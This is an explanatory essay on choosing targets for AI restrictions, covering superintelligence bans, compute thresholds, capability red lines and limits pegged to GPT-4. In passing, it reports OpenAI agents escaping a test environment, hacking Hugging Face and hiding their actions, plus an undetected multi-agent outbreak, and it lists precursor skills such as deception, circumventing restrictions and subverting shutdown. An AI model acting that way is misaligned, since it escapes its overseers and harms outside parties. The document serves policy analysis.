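# Choosing what to restrict in AI: superintelligence bans, capability red lines, compute caps and prohibited uses

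## What a restraint on AI can aim at, and how to judge the choice

Restraints on artificial intelligence (AI) are rules that forbid, limit or attach conditions to building or using AI systems. Legislatures have passed some, and politicians, campaigners and researchers have drafted many more. They differ in strictness and in their target, which is the thing a rule forbids, caps or attaches duties to.

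*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed in the US Congress by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. The word usually means AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks, but the sponsors' summary sets a lower bar, covering AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The European Union's AI Act instead uses a compute threshold, placing extra duties on any company whose general-purpose model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). The Act also bans social scoring, which means rating people by their behavior or character in a way that leads to unfair treatment.

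These rules apply to different people at different times. The superintelligence ban applies to a few laboratories and concerns machines that may not exist yet. The computation rule applies to a company while it is still planning a training run, regardless of what the model turns out to be able to do. The social scoring rule mostly affects organizations that use scoring software, such as a welfare office, rather than developers, and that software may be quite primitive.

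Public debate tends to blur these distinctions. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, and Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) complain in *Mapping AI Policy* that the media call them all "AI legislation". Outside the United States and China, lawmakers mostly restrict uses. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied places that host no developer of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Prohibitions there address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so authorities can enforce them only after harm occurs.

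### From chips to applications

Developers train a large model in a data center full of specialized chips. The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed architecture. During pretraining, the developer feeds it text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), has it predict each next token, and adjusts the parameters a little after each error. The loss is the average size of these errors, so a lower loss means the model predicts better.

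Post-training follows pretraining, and it both shapes the model's behavior and extends its abilities. It includes reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers or finished tasks. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that post-training used around 1% as much computation as pretraining, and the highest figure they knew of was 14%. Post-training could improve the model's abilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would.

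After that the model can run. This is called inference, and it uses computing power for every token the model reads or writes. The developer's own staff usually get the model first. The developer later releases it through an online service or as downloadable parameters, and other firms then build applications on it.

An AI system can cause harm before it is released. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the British Parliament, describes an internal evaluation in the summer of 2026 during which agents from an OpenAI model escaped their test environment, reached the internet, hacked the company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. A rule that applies only from the day of release would not have covered this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside auditors to look at internal use for much the same reason.

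Curl and Rozenshtein argue that early restrictions, such as those on chips or cloud computing, are blunt because nobody at that stage knows what the systems will do. A model that can discuss virology in detail might help someone make a weapon or a vaccine. Rules on applications can separate the two uses, but only if somebody monitors how people use the system, which is hard at scale.

### Levels of restraint, from widest to narrowest

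The widest target is a whole class of systems, such as superintelligence. On paper, such a ban covers every stage from development to deployment. But its trigger, the observable fact that brings a rule into force in a particular case, is what the system can do, which no one can observe until the system has been trained and tested.

A rule can instead name a reference model and forbid anything stronger. A 2023 open letter, quoted in a U.S. Senate draft bill (2026), asked laboratories to pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Such a rule takes effect just before pretraining, when the developer has to guess whether the planned model will be stronger than the reference model. It also leaves open whether each company must stay at its present level or may catch up with the leader, two options that *AI breakout time*, an essay on enforcing a pause, distinguishes.

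A capability red line has a narrower target: a dangerous ability that a system must not have, or must not have without stated safeguards. The Sanders and Casar bill also includes something similar, since its new federal agency would supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Evaluators need a working model to test, so in practice a red line takes effect between training and use.

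Other rules restrict inputs. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt the construction of new data centers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would apply at a later stage, before pretraining begins, by forbidding training runs above 10^24 operations.

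Pace is an odder target because it concerns how fast abilities grow across a series of models, so it doesn't belong to any single stage. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers two ways to control it: rules on how companies allocate their computing power, and official risk assessments. It calls well-run risk assessment ideal but acknowledges that assessments are subjective, which makes them easier for a malicious or incompetent government to get wrong.

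Bans on particular uses apply at the last stage, application. They bind anyone who uses an AI system for a forbidden purpose or sells a product made for that purpose.

The ordering is rough, because a low enough limit on computation would stop far more projects than a ban on superintelligence. A rule at one stage also doesn't cover the others. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats restrictions on training, post-training and inference as separate capacities that a government might need. The regime in *The Closing Window* (2026), for example, would prohibit large training runs but let existing systems keep running, on the view that they are not catastrophically dangerous. It would do little to prevent the misuse of models that have already been released.

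### Bans, caps, pauses and duties

The same target can be restricted more or less strictly. A ban forbids an activity in any amount and has no built-in end. A cap allows the activity up to a stated quantity. The treaty draft caps training and sets a separate cap of 10^23 operations on further post-training of models that predate the agreement.

A conditional pause forbids something until a stated event occurs. Sanders and Casar pair their ban with a pause on advanced AI development that would last until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules. A duty allows an activity but places requirements on whoever carries it out. A company whose model is above the EU's line must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

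The label on a restriction can be misleading. The U.S. Senate draft also quotes a statement by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, that calls for a "prohibition" on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Formally, this is a conditional pause, though the conditions might never be met.

A stricter rule needs a more accurate target. A duty that applies to a harmless model costs the developer some time and money on evaluations, whereas a cap prevents the model from being built. Heim and Koessler defend training computation as an inexpensive first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, but they oppose using it alone to decide which safety measures a company must take. Their case for using it to trigger duties therefore doesn't by itself justify using it to set caps.

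### Counting computation

Training compute is the total number of operations that a training run performs. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a chip or cluster can perform each second. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which reaches 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A limit in FLOP/s therefore restricts the hardware someone may own, while a limit in FLOP restricts how much computation they may do with it.

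For language models there is a simple estimate, which *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes as the common approximation:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The research group Epoch AI explains the factor of six in its guide *Estimation*. When the model makes a prediction, it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of six. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, N counts only the active ones.

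Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. This is nine times the treaty draft's cap and just under the EU's threshold. Training on another two trillion tokens would put the model above the EU's threshold.

One can check such a figure using the hardware. The European Commission (2025), in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. Nvidia's H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s, and large runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of peak. At 40%, ten thousand H100s would need about 26 days to train the model in the example.

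The precision has limits. The European Commission accepts compute estimates with an error margin of 30%, so a company could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 operations when the true figure was 1.17 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold.

### Three tests for a target

A target is **definable** if two competent judges would classify the same case alike, both before the system exists and after. Training compute mostly meets this test, except in cases near the line. Abilities are much harder to classify before the system exists. The *International Agreement* limits training by compute for this reason, stating that a limit based on the resulting system's abilities would be preferable but that nobody can confidently predict them in advance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that if a company learns only after deployment that a rule covers its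 model, it is too late to ask for care with the training data.

A target is **verifiable** if an outsider can check compliance at acceptable cost and intrusion. This is a matter of degree, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes verification as whatever makes one party justifiably more confident that another is keeping to agreed rules. Curl and Rozenshtein note that it is easy to establish whether a shipment of chips crossed a border, and much harder to establish whether a company's internal practice matches its public promises. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. Somebody also has to check who falls under the rule. With an earlier New York AI rule in mind, Bommasani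 and colleagues warn that a law may achieve little if each company decides for itself whether it is in scope.

A target is **resistant to gaming** if the easiest way to comply also reduces the danger. Gaming means following the letter of a rule while producing what the rule was meant to prevent. Heim and Koessler think compute resists gaming well, since a developer who trains with less of it generally gets a weaker model.

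Distillation, though, may let developers get around a compute limit. It means training one model on the outputs of a stronger "parent" model, and the European Commission does not require developers to count the parent's training compute. If the parent is an older model, or another company's, a developer could stay under the limit and keep much of the parent's ability. Limits on risk itself have a different weakness. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), they may tempt companies to produce artificially low risk estimates, which costs less than making a model safer.

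The tests conflict with one another. Koessler and colleagues compare limits on compute, on abilities and on risk, and find that the closer a limit is to the harm itself, the harder it is to measure. They recommend using compute to pick out models for scrutiny and abilities to trigger most safety measures, with estimates of risk helping to decide where to set the limits on abilities.

### How a proxy drifts from the danger

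Compute is a measurable proxy for the danger a rule is meant to limit, and the two are linked. In one of the fits in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.057, so ten times more compute lowers loss by about 12%. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, which can mean greater danger. But these links are only tendencies, and the rule directly limits only compute.

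Better algorithms and post-training both weaken the chain by getting the same ability out of less compute. If the post-training gains that Heim and Koessler report applied to the model in the worked example, it would perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, but its official count would hardly change. Bommasani and colleagues add that developers are shifting computation from training to inference, which a count of training operations leaves out.

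Heim and Koessler reply that more efficient algorithms are gradual technical progress and hardly count as evasion. That seems to answer the charge of gaming, but this progress still leaves the compute threshold in the wrong place, even if nobody cheats.

A fixed compute threshold can also come to cover too many models. Epoch AI estimates that the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP appeared in February 2025, and it projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. By April 2026, experts and EU governments were urging the Commission to update its own, lower threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. It is not obvious whether to raise or lower it, because more efficient training is a reason for a lower number, while evidence that models of a given size are fairly harmless is a reason for a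 higher one.

Another response is to slow the drift itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that if a treaty controls only compute, progress continues through data and algorithms. The regime in *The Closing Window* would therefore also restrict research that raises general AI capabilities or makes it easier to spread training over many sites. But this gives up some of the verifiability that made compute an attractive target, because an inspector can count chips in a building far more easily than track ideas in a research group.

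## Prohibiting superintelligence as a class of system

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the one-sentence statement on superintelligence that Hinton and Bengio signed. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only when two conditions hold: a broad consensus among scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and strong support from the public. FLI defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). In a US poll that FLI released with the statement, 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

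The statement includes no procedure for deciding when either condition holds. It leaves open how large a majority makes a consensus and whose public has to agree. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, denied that it was a ban or even a moratorium "in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On that reading, the developer would have to show that a system is safe, much as a drug company must before it can sell a medicine. A criminal law has to be more precise than a campaign statement, because people have to be able to tell in advance whether their work could send them to prison. In 2026 legislators in Washington and London tried to supply the missing definitions.

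### The American bill

Sanders and Casar published a summary of their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced the bill on September 23. Under the summary, a system is superintelligent if it meets either of two tests. The performance test covers a system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The disempowerment test covers any system that could take power away from humanity, for example by toppling or undermining the US government. A system with mediocre abilities in most fields would therefore still qualify if it could carry out a coup.

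The performance test became narrower between the two dates. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the test in the introduced bill as beating humans in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) likewise describes a system that exceeds human ability. The introduced bill drops "match" and replaces "a broad range" with "most", but its disempowerment test now also mentions the destruction of humanity.

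Individuals who break the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The penalties would also apply to attempts to get around the rules. If someone built a superintelligence anyway, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise its destruction.

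The accompanying pause on "advanced" AI would start immediately. The sponsors define advanced systems as those trained with 10^25 or more operations, the threshold at which the EU only begins to impose extra duties. After the pause, Stan reports, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Developers would also have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

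### The British bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a superintelligence bill in the British Parliament on September 8, using a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. After its introduction, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government declined. Parliament scheduled the second reading for November 13, 2026, but bills of this kind very rarely become law.

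ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* drops the comparison with human intelligence. It defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. This definition resembles the American disempowerment test but has a lower threshold, since the damage need only affect one country. A specialized hacking system that could knock out police communications across Britain might qualify, though few people would call it superintelligent.

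An earlier amendment that Sobel supported used another definition. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes superintelligence as systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. A system would have to be able to do all three, so the police hacker would probably fall outside this definition.

Under the draft bill, anyone who develops a superintelligence intentionally, or with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus a daily amount for a continuing offence. After a conviction, the court would have to order the destruction of the model, partly trained versions, datasets, source code, specialized hardware and every copy, except for items that investigators need as evidence. Following a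 voluntary safety code or intending to produce benefits would not be a defence to the intentional offence.

### Trying the definitions on cases

The definitions differ in whom they compare the system with, how far ahead it must be, and across what range of work. The table omits the American disempowerment test. The last row of the table comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) distinguishes superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which many people take to mean AI that matches human performance at all tasks.

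| Wording | Compared with | Margin | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI statement | all humans | outperforms | most cognitive tasks |
| American summary, September 3 | humans, unspecified | matches or exceeds | a broad range of domains or tasks |
| American bill as introduced | humans, unspecified | exceeds | most domains or tasks |
| ControlAI draft | no comparison | can defeat or evade state authorities | national security |
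| Suleyman | human performance | goes far beyond | all tasks |

Suppose evaluators test a system on 100 kinds of cognitive work. It beats a typical professional at 55, ties at 20 and loses at 25. It beats the best living specialist at only ten, all in mathematics and programming. The September 3 summary would cover the system because it matches or exceeds professionals at 75 tasks. The introduced bill would also cover it if "human" performance means that of a typical professional, since 55 tasks is a small majority. FLI's definition would not cover it, because FLI compares the system with all humans. If the evaluators dropped ten of the tasks at which the system beats professionals, it would beat them at only 45 of 90, and the bill would no longer cover it.

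Whether a system counts as superintelligent therefore depends on the list of tasks, and no neutral list exists. Mathematics, for example, could count as one domain or as thirty. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes the related argument that AI abilities are too uneven to measure on a single scale. Obvious mistakes don't rule out outstanding general intelligence, and excellent results on one type of task don't prove that a system's abilities are broad. In a trial, the defence could nearly always find simple tasks that the system fails, and the prosecution could find hard ones that it does better than anybody. The ControlAI draft avoids this dispute. Under its definition, skill in mathematics would not matter in itself, and skill in programming would matter to the extent that it helped the system attack computers.

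Existing frontier models are a harder case for the September 3 wording. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right and AGI means matching people at all tasks, Astra met the performance test in the summary when it was released. Under the introduced wording, someone would have to show that Astra was better than people in most domains. A law against systems that *greatly* exceed people would have allowed it.

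A ban on AI that matches human performance forbids AGI, including a system that does ordinary office work about as well as the staff it replaces. A ban only on AI that greatly exceeds human performance permits AGI, and a developer could then set thousands of copies to work on designing a successor. Someone who fears that this would quickly produce superintelligence has a reason to prefer the lower threshold. The higher threshold is also harder to measure. Evaluators can compare a system with people by giving both the same tasks, but judging whether it greatly exceeds them requires a unit for the size of its lead, and many tests have a maximum score that both the system and the best humans may reach.

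In a post that Axios quotes, Sanders called superintelligence "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". A system that met the bill's performance test but reliably obeyed its operators would not fit this description. The test doesn't measure loss of control, which seems to be the sponsors' main worry.

The phrase "can easily be modified" covers systems whose abilities appear only after further training. Without it, a developer could stop just short of the line, sell the model, and let customers train it past the line. The phrase also has some technical support, since post-training can add a great deal of ability with little computation. But "easily" has no obvious meaning. Two weeks of extra training may be easy for the laboratory that built the model but impossible for a small firm that downloaded it. A developer also may not know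 what a model could do after modification until someone tries it, perhaps years after release.

### Confirming the property too late

A ban on superintelligence forbids a property that evaluators can confirm only once the system exists. They could apply the performance test to a finished model in a secured facility. The disempowerment test is harder to apply, because the only conclusive proof that a system can overthrow a government would be an actual overthrow. Evaluators could measure component skills such as hacking, persuasion and planning, and infer from those whether the system could overthrow a government. But failing a test doesn't prove that a system lacks the skill, because it may have been poorly prompted or may do better with different tools.

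Even an obvious breach can take time to notice. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents were involved in an outbreak and sent one another tens of thousands of messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the outbreak, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Those agents were far from superintelligent. An order to destroy a more capable system would work only if the authorities reached it while every copy was still where the developer had put it.

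One answer is that a criminal penalty can deter developers from getting close to superintelligence. The ControlAI draft relies on this when it punishes recklessness. A prosecutor would have to show that there was a substantial risk of building a superintelligence, even if nobody had built one, and that a reasonable developer with the same knowledge would have stopped or properly considered the risk. This puts the decision at the right time, before a superintelligence exists, but a court would then have to judge how likely a planned training run was to produce something nobody has ever seen. AI experts disagree widely about that, so the law would need a sign of danger that is easier to observe.

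### Banning the steps on the way

Advocates of a ban tend to treat the prohibition of superintelligence as a statement of their aim and put the enforceable rules elsewhere. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who leads ControlAI, argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". The ControlAI draft first states the aim of preventing superintelligence, then adds monitoring and restriction of its precursors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes a similar approach but relies mainly on ceilings on compute.

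ControlAI sorts precursors into three groups and treats each differently:

- **Resources**, starting with computing power. Suppliers that the government designates must keep a register of customers, the amounts they use and, as far as the supplier knows, what for.
- **Skills**, meaning the ability to attack computer systems, manipulate people into harmful acts, acquire money, or develop dangerous technologies such as weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction. Developers must take precautions against material improvements, for instance by filtering training data.
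- **Accelerants**, starting with automated AI research and development. Anyone who intentionally pursues this commits an offence with the same penalties as building a superintelligence.

Evaluators can test for most of these skills today, which makes them easier to verify than superintelligence. But the draft treats them more strictly than the word "precautions" suggests. Another clause counts any activity *designed* to materially improve a precursor skill as facilitating superintelligence, an offence that carries a possible life sentence. For example, a security company might train a model to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, to find weaknesses. The same training would also make the model better at breaking in without permission. On a plain reading, the company would be committing the offence, and its good purpose would be no defence.

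According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the American bill also prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic." The bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include the ability to circumvent restrictions in order to hack computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions.

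Reason objects that this would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors wrote in September that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that most of the speedup came from the use of AI in research. A doubling might not count as "greatly" accelerating research, but the clause also covers automating it. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so a company could not defend itself simply by saying it hadn't meant to create the trait.

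The objection seems right about the scope of the clause. Whether that scope is a defect depends on what the sponsors want. People who think current systems are too dangerous would want the law to cover those systems, and the sponsors cite recent escapes and hacks as reasons for the bill. But if the sponsors want that, the bill's title is misleading. The pause would stop new models above 10^25 operations while it lasted, and the precursor clause would catch many models that companies already run, so the ban on superintelligence itself would rarely decide a case.

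Some politicians now favor banning only a precursor to superintelligence. In November, Casar said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, was an important priority for the next Congress. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna has planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Such a ban would not need to define superintelligence, but automated research is also hard to define. The Sanders and Casar bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it, according to Reason.

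ControlAI's definition of automated research has a gap. An AI system counts as autonomous only if no person has specified or approved the objectives, designs or methods before each material stage. A laboratory could therefore fall outside the definition by having an employee approve every stage, even if AI systems did nearly all of its research. The section on skills closes a similar gap by disregarding human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the section on automated research has no such wording. A court might interpret the section as if it did, but the easiest way to comply would still be to hire more people to give approvals, which would do little to reduce the danger.

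An ability on a list of precursors gives useful warning only if it appears well before superintelligence does, but the earlier it appears, the more likely it is that ordinary, useful systems have it too.

### Objections to a ban

The British government considers Sobel's bill the wrong approach and is exploring narrower measures aimed at national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Supporters of a ban also present it as a national security measure, so part of the disagreement is about timing. Sobel argues that the threat of losing control of AI grows as governments put off international talks. Narrow measures would be easier to define, but they would still let a company build a superintelligence as long as it avoided the listed harms along the way.

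In the United States the main objection is competition. President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins the AI race "wins", and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" the technology. Casar told reporters that some people in the industry object specifically to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. But in February 2026 he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. So the feasibility of a halt depends largely on whether other countries would join.

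The bill's sponsors argue that the United States should stop first and negotiate at the same time. Their bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against developers elsewhere. The ControlAI draft would also require ministers to seek a worldwide prohibition, but it exempts work done wholly outside the United Kingdom, so by itself it would give developers a reason to leave. Neither proposal removes the risk that a rival country continues development. Every strict limit that one country adopts alone carries this risk, but a ban on a class of systems is more vulnerable than most because a rival government could sincerely claim to comply under its own reading of "superintelligence".

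A halt would also have drawbacks, though supporters say they would still allow AI for medicine and science. FLI contrasts superintelligence with controllable tools that solve particular problems, and Casar has praised medical breakthroughs. This assurance is more convincing for a ban that starts far above human ability than for one that starts at 10^25 operations, because a general-purpose model above that threshold may be the best available tool for some of the research supporters want to protect.

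Reason also objects in principle to banning systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Laws on explosives already work this way, because punishing the owner after an explosion is a poor substitute for preventing it. The argument for treating superintelligence the same way depends on how likely and how large the harm is. Some people in the industry rate the risk very high. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path. But concern about superintelligence doesn't always lead to support for the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports.

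### A changed meaning for the word

On September 29, 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump ordered federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and "AI" with "SI". The order applies to official documents and communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Trump had said earlier that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December.

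On the same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control over frontier models: internal monitoring of abilities and behavior, an internal team to check that monitoring, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump described it as morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei signed but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord concerns models that companies are training and deploying now and doesn't prohibit any kind of system.

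Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Those definitions may still change. Trump asked Congress to write the new term into law and gave the White House science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. If Congress agreed, federal law could apply "super intelligence" to spam filters and medical imaging software, while the Sanders and Casar bill uses nearly the same word for machines that surpass humanity.

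A court would normally apply the definition in the statute, so a carefully drafted ban could survive even if people began using the word "superintelligence" more loosely. Looser use would do more damage to texts that rely on the word's ordinary meaning, as petitions, opinion polls and diplomatic statements usually do. A government could sign a declaration on controlling superintelligence and later claim that company audits of existing chatbots fulfilled it. Drafters can avoid this problem by specifying the ability they mean to forbid. The central definition in the ControlAI draft already does so, and it would work just as well with a different term.

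## Limits set by reference to a named model or to the frontier

A drafter who doesn't want to define superintelligence can forbid anything stronger than a system that already exists. The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* did this in March 2023, asking all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. According to the passage quoted in the U.S. Senate draft bill, the letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies couldn't arrange one quickly.

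An existing model has an advantage as a reference point because people can learn about its dangers by using it, while anything stronger is less familiar. In October 2023, the president of the Future of Life Institute told US senators that the pause was meant to let institutions, safety tools and the understanding of risks catch up (Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*). By then more than 30,000 people had signed the call for a pause.

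The request gave no measure of power and no list of key actors, and it left unclear whether further training of GPT-4 itself would count. The letter described the pause as a step back from "ever-larger" models, which suggests that "powerful" referred to size. It also urged developers to make existing systems more accurate, which could itself have broken the pause if "powerful" meant scoring well on tests. But OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so a rival trying to comply with a size limit couldn't have known what it was.

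No government imposed a moratorium, and no leading laboratory announced it was joining the pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he didn't present this as agreement with the letter. Google said in May that it was training Gemini. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company in July. According to Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Gemini Ultra was the largest model of 2023 and took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That is more than twice the usual estimate for GPT-4.

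### Four readings of "more powerful"

"More powerful than GPT-4" could mean that a model was trained with more compute, scores higher on benchmarks, ranks higher on an index that combines many benchmarks, or has more abilities. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how far these meanings can diverge.

DeepSeek's technical report gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The formula C = 6ND then yields 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is consistent with the roughly 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining that DeepSeek reported, since each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion FLOP/s, or 35% of its peak speed at the usual precision.

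The figure for GPT-4 is much less certain. According to an unconfirmed 2023 leak, the model had about 280 billion active parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens, which gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, DeepSeek-V3 took less than a sixth as much compute. The estimate would have to be more than six times too high for DeepSeek-V3 to have used more compute than GPT-4.

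The two models rank in the opposite order on benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4, and DeepSeek reported 87.1% for its model before post-training, both with five worked examples in the prompt. A lead of 0.7 points may not mean much, but the gap is larger on the hardest part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where DeepSeek reported 59% and Anthropic had listed GPT-4 at about 36%.

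A combined index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score, should therefore favor DeepSeek-V3 more clearly than MMLU alone does. It also makes cherry-picking harder, although the score still depends on which benchmarks it includes.

Comparing abilities does not settle whether GPT-4 or DeepSeek-V3 is more powerful. GPT-4 could interpret images, whereas DeepSeek-V3 handled only text. DeepSeek-V3 could take in about 128,000 tokens at once, roughly four times as many as the original GPT-4 at its largest setting. If "more powerful" means able to do everything the reference model can do and more, neither model is more powerful.

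| Reading | Original GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | Is DeepSeek-V3 more powerful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, estimated | about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| MMLU score | 86.4% | 87.1% | Yes, narrowly |
| Combined index | lower on hard tests | higher on hard tests | Very probably |
| List of abilities | text and images | text only, but much longer | Neither model is |

The name of the reference model can also be ambiguous. OpenAI later sold GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and a company could argue that either of them was "GPT-4". The choice of benchmark can also decide whether a model counts as exceeding the reference. In DeepSeek's own comparison, DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on MMLU but much lower on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall (25% against 38%). A rule would have to name a dated version and specify which tests count.

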